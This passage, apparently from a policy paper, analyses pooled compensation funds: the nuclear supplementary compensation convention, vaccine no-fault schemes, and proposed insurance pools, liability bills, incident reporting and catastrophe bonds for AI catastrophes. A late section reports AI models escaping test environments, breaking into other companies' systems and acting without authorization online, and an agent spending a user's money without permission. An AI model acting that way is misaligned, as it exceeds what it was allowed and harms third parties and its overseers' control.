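The convention had 12 members in April 2026: Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK joined on 1 January, according to the UK government's *Notice of commencement* (2026). France, Russia and China are not members, though all three run large reactor fleets. Only Canada and the United States share a land border, although the treaty is meant to help with harm to neighbouring countries.

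The money comes in two layers. The state where the reactor stands must first make at least SDR 300 million (about $402 million) available under its own law. If that is not enough, every member contributes public money to a second layer, which works like a retrospective premium for governments. The text of the treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998), sets each state's share in three steps:

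1. The state owes SDR 300 for each megawatt of heat its reactors can produce.
2. The members add another 10% to the total from step 1 and divide that 10% according to how much each pays towards the United Nations budget.
3. A cap limits each state to a percentage of everyone's combined contributions. The percentage is the state's UN rate plus 8 points, and it rises as the members' total reactor capacity grows.

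The US Energy Department worked through an example in 2014, when it expected six members. The United States had 307,000 of their 450,000 megawatts.

- **For its reactors**, it would owe 307,000 × 300 = SDR 92.1 million.
- **For the UN part**, the members would share 10% of SDR 135 million, or SDR 13.5 million. The United States paid 22% of the UN budget and all six together paid 36.62%, so its share would be about 60%, or SDR 8.1 million.
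- **Before the cap**, that makes SDR 100.2 million.
- **The cap** is 22% + 8% = 30% of the combined SDR 148.5 million, which is SDR 44.55 million (about $60 million at the December 2026 rate).

A country with 68% of the reactors would therefore owe 30% of the nominal total, and other countries would not make up the difference. But the cap does not apply to the country whose reactor had the accident, so if the reactor were American, the United States would owe the full SDR 100.2 million.

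The contribution is otherwise flat, taking no account of a reactor's age or safety record.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) estimates that the second layer would provide about £120 million per accident (roughly $150 million), of which Britain would pay £6.6 million. The damage to the public from Fukushima was reportedly some 600 times that amount. For an accident in the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the convention to contribute up to about $57 million on top of the $16.3 billion already available under the Price-Anderson Act. Wider membership would help only a little. If all 30 countries with working reactors in 2014 had joined, the formula would have produced about SDR 330 million, or $442 million.

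Governments have been trying to attract more members by making it cheaper to join. In January 2026 a conference agreed by consensus that states without reactors should pay nothing. This would release only Benin and Montenegro from paying and cost the fund SDR 3,756, or about £4,000, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026). The change takes effect only once all twelve members ratify it.

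### A notice that is really a claim

Under the convention, the state whose courts have jurisdiction, normally the one where the accident happened, must inform the other members as soon as the damage looks likely to exceed the first layer and their contributions may be needed. That state then asks for the money as it needs it.

This gives a government some reason to be open, because it gets no help unless it asks. But the duty begins only when the damage is likely to exceed $402 million. By then neighbouring countries probably know, so the notice is closer to an insurance claim than to a warning. The article sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for lateness. Australia's livestock agreement has both, but Australian states have a federal government above them.

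The duty to warn is in a separate treaty, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments wrote within months of Chernobyl. The convention has far more members than the compensation fund, and they joined without a promise of money.

Half of the fund's second layer can go to victims anywhere in the member states. The other half is reserved for damage outside the country that had the accident, to the extent that the first half has not covered it. With a fund of £120 million, that reserves £60 million for victims abroad. This reserve does not apply if the country that had the accident had promised at least SDR 600 million of its own, open to victims both at home and abroad. The fund also pays for reasonable preventive measures when an accident poses a grave and imminent threat, even if no radiation escapes, so if a government warns early and the alarm proves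 false, its neighbours do not bear the whole cost.

Victims on land in a country outside the treaty generally get nothing from the second layer. If an Indian reactor contaminated Bangladesh, Bangladeshi farmers could not draw on that layer. Victims in member states depend on the courts of the country that harmed them, because those courts normally hear all the claims.

The accident state's law may let the contributing governments recover their money from a reactor operator that was at fault, but the convention's recourse article gives them no such claim against the government that licensed the reactor or kept quiet about the accident.

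### Sending the bill to the suppliers

The United States intends to pass its share on to American companies that sell nuclear equipment and services, on the grounds that the convention benefits them by directing claims to the reactor's operator rather than its suppliers. Under a 2007 law, these companies would pay the whole US contribution for an accident abroad that the Price-Anderson Act does not cover.

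The law requires a "risk-informed" formula, and the Federal Register's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Contingent Cost Allocation* (2014) proposes two alternatives. The first is based on what each company sells, with a weight of 2 for items more likely to give rise to a claim after an accident and 1 for less critical items. The second is based on which part of the nuclear industry a company supplies. Both exclude small suppliers and cap what any one company can owe. Companies could pay at once or in installments over five years with interest, and they would have to report their nuclear exports every year, starting with a list of past sales.

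This contribution would be rated by risk, unlike those to the oil funds or the Price-Anderson industry layer, but only crudely. The formula accounts for how dangerous a type of part is, but not for how careful its manufacturer is. A supplier's bill would also depend on an accident at a foreign plant whose operators it does not control. The formula might therefore affect what American companies choose to export more than how well they make it.

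The formula has also proved very hard to finish. The U.S. Code gave the Energy Department three years from December 2007 to settle it and required a review every five years. The department asked for comments in 2010 and published its proposal in 2014. The American Action Forum (2024) recorded that by spring 2024 the rule was on the government's list of long-term actions. In February 2025 the Congressional Research Service still described the formula as under development and reported that the industry was worried about how the department would divide the bill. No final rule appears to have followed by late 2026. If the United States still cannot agree, sixteen years after its own deadline, on how to split about $60 million among its own companies, rival governments seem a long way from agreeing on a risk-based formula for splitting much larger sums.

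### Vaccines without lawsuits

A different international pool was designed to pay individuals directly. COVAX bought and shared COVID-19 vaccines, and in 2021 the World Health Organization opened a no-fault compensation programme for people in the 92 poorer countries and territories that received doses with donors' help. Donors financed it through a small charge on each dose. Claimants had to have a serious injury and link it to the vaccine. Anyone who accepted the lump sum gave up the right to sue over the injury. Governments had to promise to cover manufacturers' liability before receiving vaccines. COVAX closed at the end of 2023 after delivering nearly two billion doses.

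In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a comparison of cross-border compensation schemes, Tran (2026) points out that the programme offered cover even in war zones and in countries without working courts or insurance markets. This is an advantage over the nuclear convention, which relies on the courts of the state where the accident happened.

Like the oil funds, though, the programme is a weak test of candour, because the injured person made the claim and nobody had to admit anything. Neither the manufacturers nor the governments that gave the injections paid more when more people got hurt. The programme shows that states will support an international no-fault scheme when they all want the same product quickly and donors cover the cost.

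### What a warning costs a government

Unlike a company, a government that causes an accident often does not expect a bill for damages. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union paid no compensation to other countries. It belonged to no nuclear liability treaty, and no government pressed a formal claim. One of the few exceptions came after a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about C$6 million towards the clean-up and got C$3 million.

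Step 2 of the argument for candour, that a pool lowers what the admitting party pays, therefore applies only weakly to governments. They hardly ever have to pay compensation, so a pool cannot save them much. Almost all the harm a government suffers from an admission comes from something other than compensation.

Lost trade is the easiest part to measure. In December 2003 the United States announced that it had found one case of mad cow disease. Dozens of countries stopped buying American beef, and exports fell by roughly $3 billion the following year. Travel can stop just as fast. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries began banning flights within a day or so, although nobody had shown that the variant arose there. The South African government complained that it was being punished for its skill at detecting new variants.

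A fund could in principle make up for lost trade, but it would have to be far larger than the nuclear one. Suppose a warning costs a country $3 billion in exports, and that it loses the same amount if it stays silent and others discover the problem. With a 90% chance of discovery, silence costs it $2.7 billion on average, so a payment of $300 million would be enough to make warning worthwhile. That is twice the nuclear convention's entire second layer. If the chance of discovery is 30%, silence costs only $0.9 billion on average, and the payment would have to be $2.1 billion, or 14 times the second layer. Paying a country for the markets it loses after its own accident would also create moral hazard. The existing nuclear fund compensates for harm from radiation, so an exporter whose uncontaminated crop nobody will buy would have a doubtful claim at best.

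The chance of discovery matters as much for a government as it did for the invented firm. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power plant, and the Soviet government made its first public announcement that evening. The Swedish detection prompted this partial admission, even though no fund was offering to pay for one.

Money can't offset some of the other consequences a government faces when it gives warning. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Admitting the leak would have exposed a secret weapons programme and a breach of the treaty banning biological weapons, and the country would have risked sanctions. Russia's president acknowledged the military's role only in 1992. No realistic payment would have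 persuaded the Soviet government to disclose the leak. The nuclear convention does not cover such cases, since it applies only to installations used for peaceful purposes.

Political blame is harder to judge. Leaders can lose office over an accident, but they can also lose it over a cover-up. A fund that paid foreign victims promptly might make the dispute between governments less angry, but it probably can't do more than that for a government's reputation.

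### Rivals in the same pool

Tran doubts that governments will agree on a fund for AI accidents that cross borders, mainly because the countries that matter most, the United States and China, are competing to keep or gain an advantage in AI. Because of this rivalry and differences in how much they disclose about their systems, each has reason to distrust what the other reports. Tran adds that a government that puts national security and economic dominance first may prefer to let other countries bear the harm.

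To set up a fund, governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI accident, and on whether a country with few AI companies should help pay for the mistakes of a country with many. Tran notes that nuclear states had similar disputes over whether cautious countries should answer for mismanagement elsewhere. The two older nuclear liability systems, one western European and the other open to all UN members, ran separately until the late 1980s. A fund would create moral hazard between states as well. If everyone shares the losses while one country keeps the profits, that country has less reason to regulate its companies, and others may relax their own rules to keep up.

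The nuclear convention's membership fits this account fairly well, since neither China nor Russia has joined. In western Europe, where the members are neighbours and mostly allies, governments have promised more. Tran puts their jointly funded layer at €300 million or more, over twice the wider convention's.

But rival states do sometimes join the same fund. Russia belongs to the 1992 oil fund alongside France and the United Kingdom, which have agreed to step up boardings of Russia's shadow fleet. It probably helps that oil companies, not governments, pay the levy, and that the fund can check a spill without access to anyone's secrets. Investigating an AI accident would often require such access. Tran describes how a fault in one widely used model can spread through the many products other companies build on it, in several countries at once, which makes the source hard to establish. Investigators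 might need to examine the model itself, and a government that regards it as a strategic asset would be reluctant to let them.

Tran sees one opening in fast-moving emergencies, which sometimes push states into cooperation they would otherwise refuse, as financial crises have done through the International Monetary Fund. The early-notification treaty came about in much the same way, five months after Chernobyl. But diplomats did not adopt the compensation fund until eleven years after the accident, and it took another eighteen years to come into force.

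## Pooled funds proposed for AI catastrophes

A national fund for AI accidents would not require trust between the United States and China, but it would still have to make rival companies pay for one another's accidents. It would also have to build on an insurance market in which insurers have been reducing coverage.

### What insurers will cover

Most business insurance policies do not mention AI, so people in the industry generally assume that these policies cover it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that act with little or no human supervision) came from policies that did not mention AI, and nobody had set a price for that exposure.

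In 2026 more than 60 insurers filed for permission to exclude AI from those policies, and US state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS. One insurer's wording bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG says it has no current plans to apply the one it filed.

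Insurers usually limit specialist AI cover to between $25 million and $50 million per customer. The largest developers can buy more, but not nearly enough. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million. Its competitor Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which it is paying from its own funds.

Developers also protect themselves by contract. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the amount that customer paid in the previous twelve months. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, and most victims of a catastrophe would have no contract with the developer.

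Insurers worry most that a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Three companies supply the underlying model for more than 80% of business deployments, so a defect in one of those models could affect customers who have nothing else in common. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey consider such worries exaggerated and expect a dedicated insurance market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary claims. But cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private insurers will struggle to cover a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars and will be unable to cover much more.

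### Five proposals

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) would make the leading developers jointly pay whatever the responsible one cannot. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) proposes several layers of private and public money, and Allen's report recommends that Congress prepare a federal layer to add above a similar arrangement. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. The oldest proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), would have the government insure developers directly and charge them for it.

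Some of these people would gain if their advice were followed. Trout wrote the 2024 proposal as an independent researcher, but by the time he led the writing of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, he worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. His many co-authors include staff of the insurers Generali and QBE, the broker Aon, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim. Insurers would benefit if the state took the losses they least want to cover. Allen's report recommends licensed private auditors for AI, and was paid for by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes them. A member of Fathom's staff is also among Trout's co-authors.

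| Proposal | When shared money is due | Who pays it | Ceiling | Must a developer be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | The responsible firm cannot pay in full | The other leading developers, by estimated riskiness | None stated | Yes, under whatever law applies |
| *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | Losses exceed ordinary insurance | A mutual owned by developers, bond investors, the rest of the industry, then government | Industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars; total left open | Yes; it favours strict liability |
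| CSIS | Losses exceed the private layer; federal money needs an official certificate | The whole industry by retrospective premium, then government | To be set once loss data exist | Yes, for liability claims |
| Stetler | Recurring losses go to the pool, extreme ones to government | An industry-run pool and federal reinsurance | The pool takes only non-catastrophic losses | Yes; it builds on liability insurance |
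| Trout (2024) | A disaster is too large to insure | Government, financed by a fee on each training run | None stated | Yes; the developer alone, and strictly |

Friedman models his design on the associations through which American insurers pay a failed insurer's customers. By default the other firms owe nothing until the responsible firm has run out of money, so the design adds very little moral hazard beyond what a judgment-proof firm already has. But he notes that bankruptcy might destroy a firm that was close to an important safety discovery, or hand its staff and technology to someone less careful. He therefore also considers starting the shared payments earlier, at a fixed sum or when an official decides, and treating them as loans that the responsible firm must repay.

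Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman suggests estimating from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These are mostly measures of scale. A developer that tested its models twice as thoroughly would owe the same, so the charge would work much like the oil levy or the premium per reactor. Trout made the same complaint about the fees the government once charged nuclear plants, which rose with a plant's maximum power and so rewarded no precaution other than building a smaller plant.

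To do better, somebody has to measure how much care developers take. Allen proposes that developers hire licensed auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that customers' demand for safe products would normally make a company pay for a rigorous test, but much of the danger from AI falls on third parties. Allen answers that the state would police the auditors' independence, for instance by barring them from owning shares in the companies they check.

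Trout's 2024 scheme relies on expert surveys instead of audits. Each year a government agency would ask experts, including the developers, how likely particular disasters are if someone trains a model of a given size. A developer would then pay a fee for each large training run, based on the answers. To encourage honesty, the agency would pay respondents more when their answer proved more common than the group had predicted. It could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The fee is due before any accident, like a tank insurer's premium in Michigan, so it gives a developer little reason to hide one. But a disclosed accident would presumably make the experts more pessimistic the following year and raise fees, which is a mild form of experience rating. Trout called for more tests of the survey method.

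*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes layered coverage that is closer to Price-Anderson. Ordinary insurers would pay first, followed by a mutual through which developers insure one another, modelled partly on the reactor owners' mutual, NEIL. Bond investors might add some money, and the rest of the industry could be liable for what a bankrupt firm could not pay. The government would take losses beyond that, in return for security requirements or contributions. CSIS reports the paper's rough figures as about $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

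Allen wants Congress to design the federal layer now but activate it later, because nobody yet has the loss data to set its size. He suggests collecting incident reports first. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggest another source of data, based on what the US Treasury does for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, was estimated to cost more than $240 billion. The same exercise for AI would produce guesses, but using them is probably better than copying the nuclear figures, because insurers price risks for a living.

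A promise to cover someone's worst losses is worth something to them even if it never pays out, which is why economists have argued for decades about the size of the Price-Anderson subsidy. So Allen isn't quite right to argue that the backstop will cost nothing if private insurance turns out to be enough and the backstop never has to pay.

Stetler instead proposes that developers share the recurring, non-catastrophic losses and that the government reinsure the extreme ones. Such a pool would at least handle claims regularly, unlike the nuclear industry layer or the Supplementary Fund. But frequent small losses are the ones insurers can most easily learn to price for each customer separately, and taxpayers would cover the rare huge ones, where developers might have the strongest reason to watch each other.

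### Liability still comes first

Under all five schemes, victims of an AI accident are paid only if a developer is found liable or settles on that basis. Friedman writes that his scheme "loses its bite" if courts rarely find developers liable, because firms would then have little reason to fear paying a share of the damages. Even under strict liability, victims would have to show whose model caused the harm. The oil funds pay for spills even when nobody can identify the tanker. The AI schemes have no equivalent provision, so they spread the cost of an accident but still depend on assigning blame for it.

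A few people have proposed funds that are closer to true no-fault. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes one for harm done by AI agents. Administrators would check only that the harm occurred and belonged to a covered category, then pay according to a schedule. He suggests starting with narrow trials, such as one covering unauthorized payments above a minimum size by financial agents. Most of his examples involve small losses, such as the $31.43 of a journalist's money that an OpenAI agent spent on eggs without permission.

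Haykel sees several obstacles, including a lack of data for setting contributions. If joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid subsidizing the rest, which would leave the fund with the worst risks. He also worries about moral hazard, and suggests that a fund could pay victims at once and recover the money from the responsible company later, as the US oil spill fund does.

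Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a narrower, state-backed no-fault scheme modelled on vaccine compensation. It would cover people hurt during supervised trials in which a regulator has exempted a company from some of the normal rules. Because the state has helped to create the danger, it seems fair that it should help to pay. Tran notes in the later paper on cross-border harm that, outside such cases, few scholars want the state to underwrite everything, because the public would carry the losses while companies kept the profits.

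South Africa's plan may be the most ambitious. A draft national policy included an "AI Insurance Superfund" for people harmed by automated decisions in areas such as banking and payments, according to the news site Claw Times. The draft used the country's Road Accident Fund as its model. That fund pays only when someone other than the victim drove negligently or otherwise wrongfully, so a faithful copy would also require someone to be at fault.

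The no-fault proposals are therefore mostly for everyday harm, and the proposals for catastrophes mostly depend on liability.

### A $30 billion loss

Suppose a court holds one of five large developers liable for a catastrophe that did $30 billion of damage. That developer must pay the first $500 million itself. All five then share the next $20 billion equally, and the state pays the rest.

- **The responsible developer** pays $0.5 billion plus a fifth of $20 billion, which makes $4.5 billion, or 15% of the damage.
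- **The other four** pay $4 billion each, or $16 billion in all.
- **The state** pays $9.5 billion.

The responsible developer pays only an eighth more than each of its rivals. If it had insured the first layer, it would pay the same as they do, just as the owner of a failed reactor pays the same as other reactor owners.

With so few members, though, each one bears a far larger share of the cost of its own accidents than a reactor owner does. A developer that prevents a dollar of damage covered by the pool saves itself 20 cents, compared with about one cent for the owner of one of 95 reactors. This advantage over the nuclear scheme ends once damage reaches $20.5 billion. A developer that kept a $30 billion disaster down to $21 billion would save nothing, and it would still owe $4.5 billion if the damage reached $100 billion.

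A fifth is also a small share for the hypothetical firm used earlier to compare reporting with care. With a 20% share, the firm would report an accident once the penalty for hiding one reached about 74, compared with 180 under full liability. But it still would not buy the precaution, which would save it 2 a year and cost 4.

The table compares this pool with two alternatives, assuming that the responsible developer can raise no more than $12 billion.

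| Arrangement | Responsible developer | Other four developers | State | Victims' unpaid losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered pool | $4.5 billion | $16 billion | $9.5 billion | none |
| Friedman's default scheme | $12 billion | $18 billion | none | none |
| Unlimited liability, no pool | $12 billion | none | none | $18 billion |

Friedman's scheme does best here on both compensation and prevention, because the responsible firm loses everything and the victims are still paid in full. That result depends on whether four competitors can each pay $4.5 billion at what may be the worst moment in their industry's history.

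An event bad enough to trigger the pool would probably also cut the value of every AI company, and regulators might suspend several companies' models at once. Some developers are young firms that spend investors' money quickly. If two of the five could not pay and the other three did not make up the difference, the layered pool would collect $12 billion instead of $20 billion, and the state's share would rise from $9.5 billion to $17.5 billion. Reactor owners face the same danger, but many also sell power from gas or wind, and people keep buying electricity after an accident.

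### What developers admitted in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had spent about four days inside its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI, which had escaped a closed test environment. In early August Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company during a similar test. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had acted without authorization on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. According to CSIS, such disclosures had become monthly.

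No fund was offering to share the cost of these incidents, so developers can be candid without a pool, but the incidents don't show much more than that. The costs were small compared with those of a catastrophe. In the Hugging Face case, the intruder touched no customer data, and Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the AI had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when Allen wrote about it in August. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in first, so OpenAI was explaining something already public. It is also unknown how many incidents developers kept to themselves.

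These cases show that the proposed pools would have changed little. Step 2 of the argument for candour is that a pool lowers what the admitting party pays. With a first layer of $500 million, a developer that admitted a $100 million accident would pay all of it, as it does now. Friedman's default scheme gives no discount until the firm has lost everything. Making the responsible firm pay first protects prevention in his scheme, but it also removes nearly all the relief that might have made the firm more open.

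Damage to reputation is probably the larger part of what a developer loses by admitting a serious failure. Trout's later article for LawAI, a legal research institute, describes developers as competing in a race where the winner takes most of the market, and start-ups as promising their investors very fast growth. A developer that admits a serious failure may lose customers and investors to the same rivals that share its compensation bill. The pool does not prevent this loss, and could even increase it if four competitors began to complain in public about having to pay.

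*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that companies will bury forensic findings, which gives some indirect support to step 1, that fear of paying delays admission. But the companies mainly fear creating evidence of negligence, and a pool that pays only after a court finds someone liable does not reduce that fear. Strict liability would reduce it somewhat, because claims would no longer depend on whether the company was careless.

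### Would rivals watch each other?

Friedman hopes that sharing the bill will make developers monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards. He treats moral hazard as useful, because a firm that suspects its peers of becoming careless has more reason to pressure them. With five equal members, 80% of each firm's expected bill comes from disasters at the other four. Each firm also gets 20% of the benefit from preventing a disaster at another, so it has much more reason to pay for inspections than the owner of a single reactor would.

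All five members want to hear about a dangerous model as early as possible, but only until it causes an accident. After a $30 billion accident, each of the four members not at fault would save $4 billion if no court ever held a member responsible. All five members then have a reason to dispute the cause, and to hope that the member that knows the most about it reveals as little as possible.

There may be more to dispute after an AI accident than after a nuclear meltdown, when everyone knows which reactor melted. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that to find out whether a model or the product built on it caused a failure, investigators may have to rerun the original instructions on the bare model and check the data that another company used to adapt it. A web page may have diverted the agent from its task and since disappeared. If investigators cannot trace the accident, a pool that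 pays only after a finding of liability would leave the victims with nothing. Compulsory records of what each system did would probably help more than any change to the layers.

Developers would also have to show their competitors how their models work. Friedman points out that many large American law firms compete and still insure each other through mutuals. That is a fair precedent for sharing money but a less convincing one for sharing secrets, because a law firm can prove that it has good procedures without revealing anything a rival could sell. Nuclear operators do inspect each other's plants, but a reactor owner can seldom use a good safety idea to take another's customers.

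Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because competitors who meet to discuss safety could also agree to delay products or keep prices up. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against the damage to competition, but he would write an explicit exemption into the law to remove doubt. The exemption would need careful limits, because an agreement not to release a certain kind of model for six months could be either a precaution the pool is meant to encourage or a way to protect the market leader, and outsiders might not be able to tell which.

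Some dangerous models would come from developers outside the pool. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run and alter copies that the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw. If the developer was foreign or insolvent, the pool would have to either refuse to compensate the victims or charge its members for an outsider's accident, much as oil importers pay for spills from uninsured tankers. Members would resent paying even more if the outsider's model was free and competed with theirs.

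### Asking for reports directly

Governments can require reports without setting up a pool. Under a law signed in July 2026, Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The requirement applies regardless of who pays compensation, and regulators have a clear breach to punish if a developer fails to report. It may not last, since a draft federal law would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Allen thinks it is a close call whether that would include the Illinois duties. The draft also contains federal rules on reporting incidents.

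For less serious events, Allen recommends copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports of near misses every year. NASA removes the names, and people who file reports get some limited protection from enforcement. The system addresses the fear of punishment and damage to reputation, which a compensation pool does not, and it works without sharing compensation costs. It also collects small warnings that a fund for catastrophes would never receive.

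Anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. A pilot who reports a near miss is one of many thousands, but an anonymous report about a very advanced model could have come from only a handful of companies, and a competitor might guess which. Companies should also be required to report severe incidents, because one facing a huge claim will not volunteer the evidence in exchange for a promise of confidentiality. Allen therefore wants a compulsory track too, with a law to keep the reports out of lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. That protection would make reporting less risky for companies but could leave victims without the best proof of what happened, a serious problem if they must prove it before they can be paid.

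### Full liability, with no pool

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would rather make developers pay for everything. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states from 2026, imposes strict liability on the largest developers when an AI model does any of the following:

- kills at least 100 people
- seriously injures or sickens at least 500
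- significantly disrupts critical infrastructure
- does more than $1 billion of damage to property

The bill does not limit liability or create a fund. If several large developers contributed to a model, for example because one adapted another's, a victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, and they can then divide it according to how much of the harm each one caused. A company that only uses the model is not liable under the bill. A developer that publishes a model's weights stays liable for five years for any catastrophe it could reasonably have foreseen, including one caused by an altered copy. This addresses the open-weight problem more directly than any of the pools does, provided that the developer is within reach of an American court and has money.

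The bill gives a developer that can pay the strongest incentive to take care, but it also makes admitting responsibility as expensive as possible and offers nothing in return. The thresholds may soften this slightly, because a developer that raises the alarm early enough to keep the damage below them avoids liability under the bill, though not under other laws. When the damage is well above the thresholds, a developer with $12 billion can lose no more in a $30 billion catastrophe than in a $12 billion one, and $18 billion of the victims' losses in the larger catastrophe go unpaid.

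The bill and Friedman's scheme would fit together fairly well. His pool needs effective liability law, which the bill would supply, and the bill needs someone to pay when a developer cannot. But one clause would have to change first. To stop developers from passing the cost to their customers, the bill cancels any contract that makes a person "other than a frontier AI developer" cover a developer's liability. Read literally, that would cancel an ordinary insurance policy, and perhaps coverage from a mutual that developers had set up as a separate company, which the institute presumably did not intend.

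### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds would raise money from outside the industry. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil describe how a developer could sell one. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest every year. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, some or all of the money goes towards compensation and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

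The authors guess that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year, and would want another 8% to 12%, four to six times the expected loss, for taking on such an uncertain risk. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value each year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, that $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. Even $500 million would cover less than 2% of a $30 billion loss.

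They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At $5 billion, the bonds would cover a sixth of the loss, but developers would pay $500 million to $700 million a year for protection against an expected loss of $100 million.

The bonds are reliable because the money is already in the bank when the disaster happens, so payment does not depend on four frightened competitors. The interest rate could also rise and fall with an independent score of each developer's safety, making it a risk-rated contribution. Producing a score that investors trust is about as hard as measuring care for a pool, but a developer might be more willing to admit investors' inspectors than a rival's, because investors have no competing products to protect.

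The effect on candour depends on what triggers the payment. A court judgment would be an accurate trigger but a slow one, and it would make developers afraid to confess again. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, could release the money within weeks and without any finding of fault. The developer would then have an incentive to report the event, because the payment would help meet its liabilities, much as farmers were paid for a sick ewe once scrapie was confirmed. Investors would have the opposite incentive and would contest every doubtful case. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid arguments over which company was responsible, but the proposal acknowledges that it would also weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.
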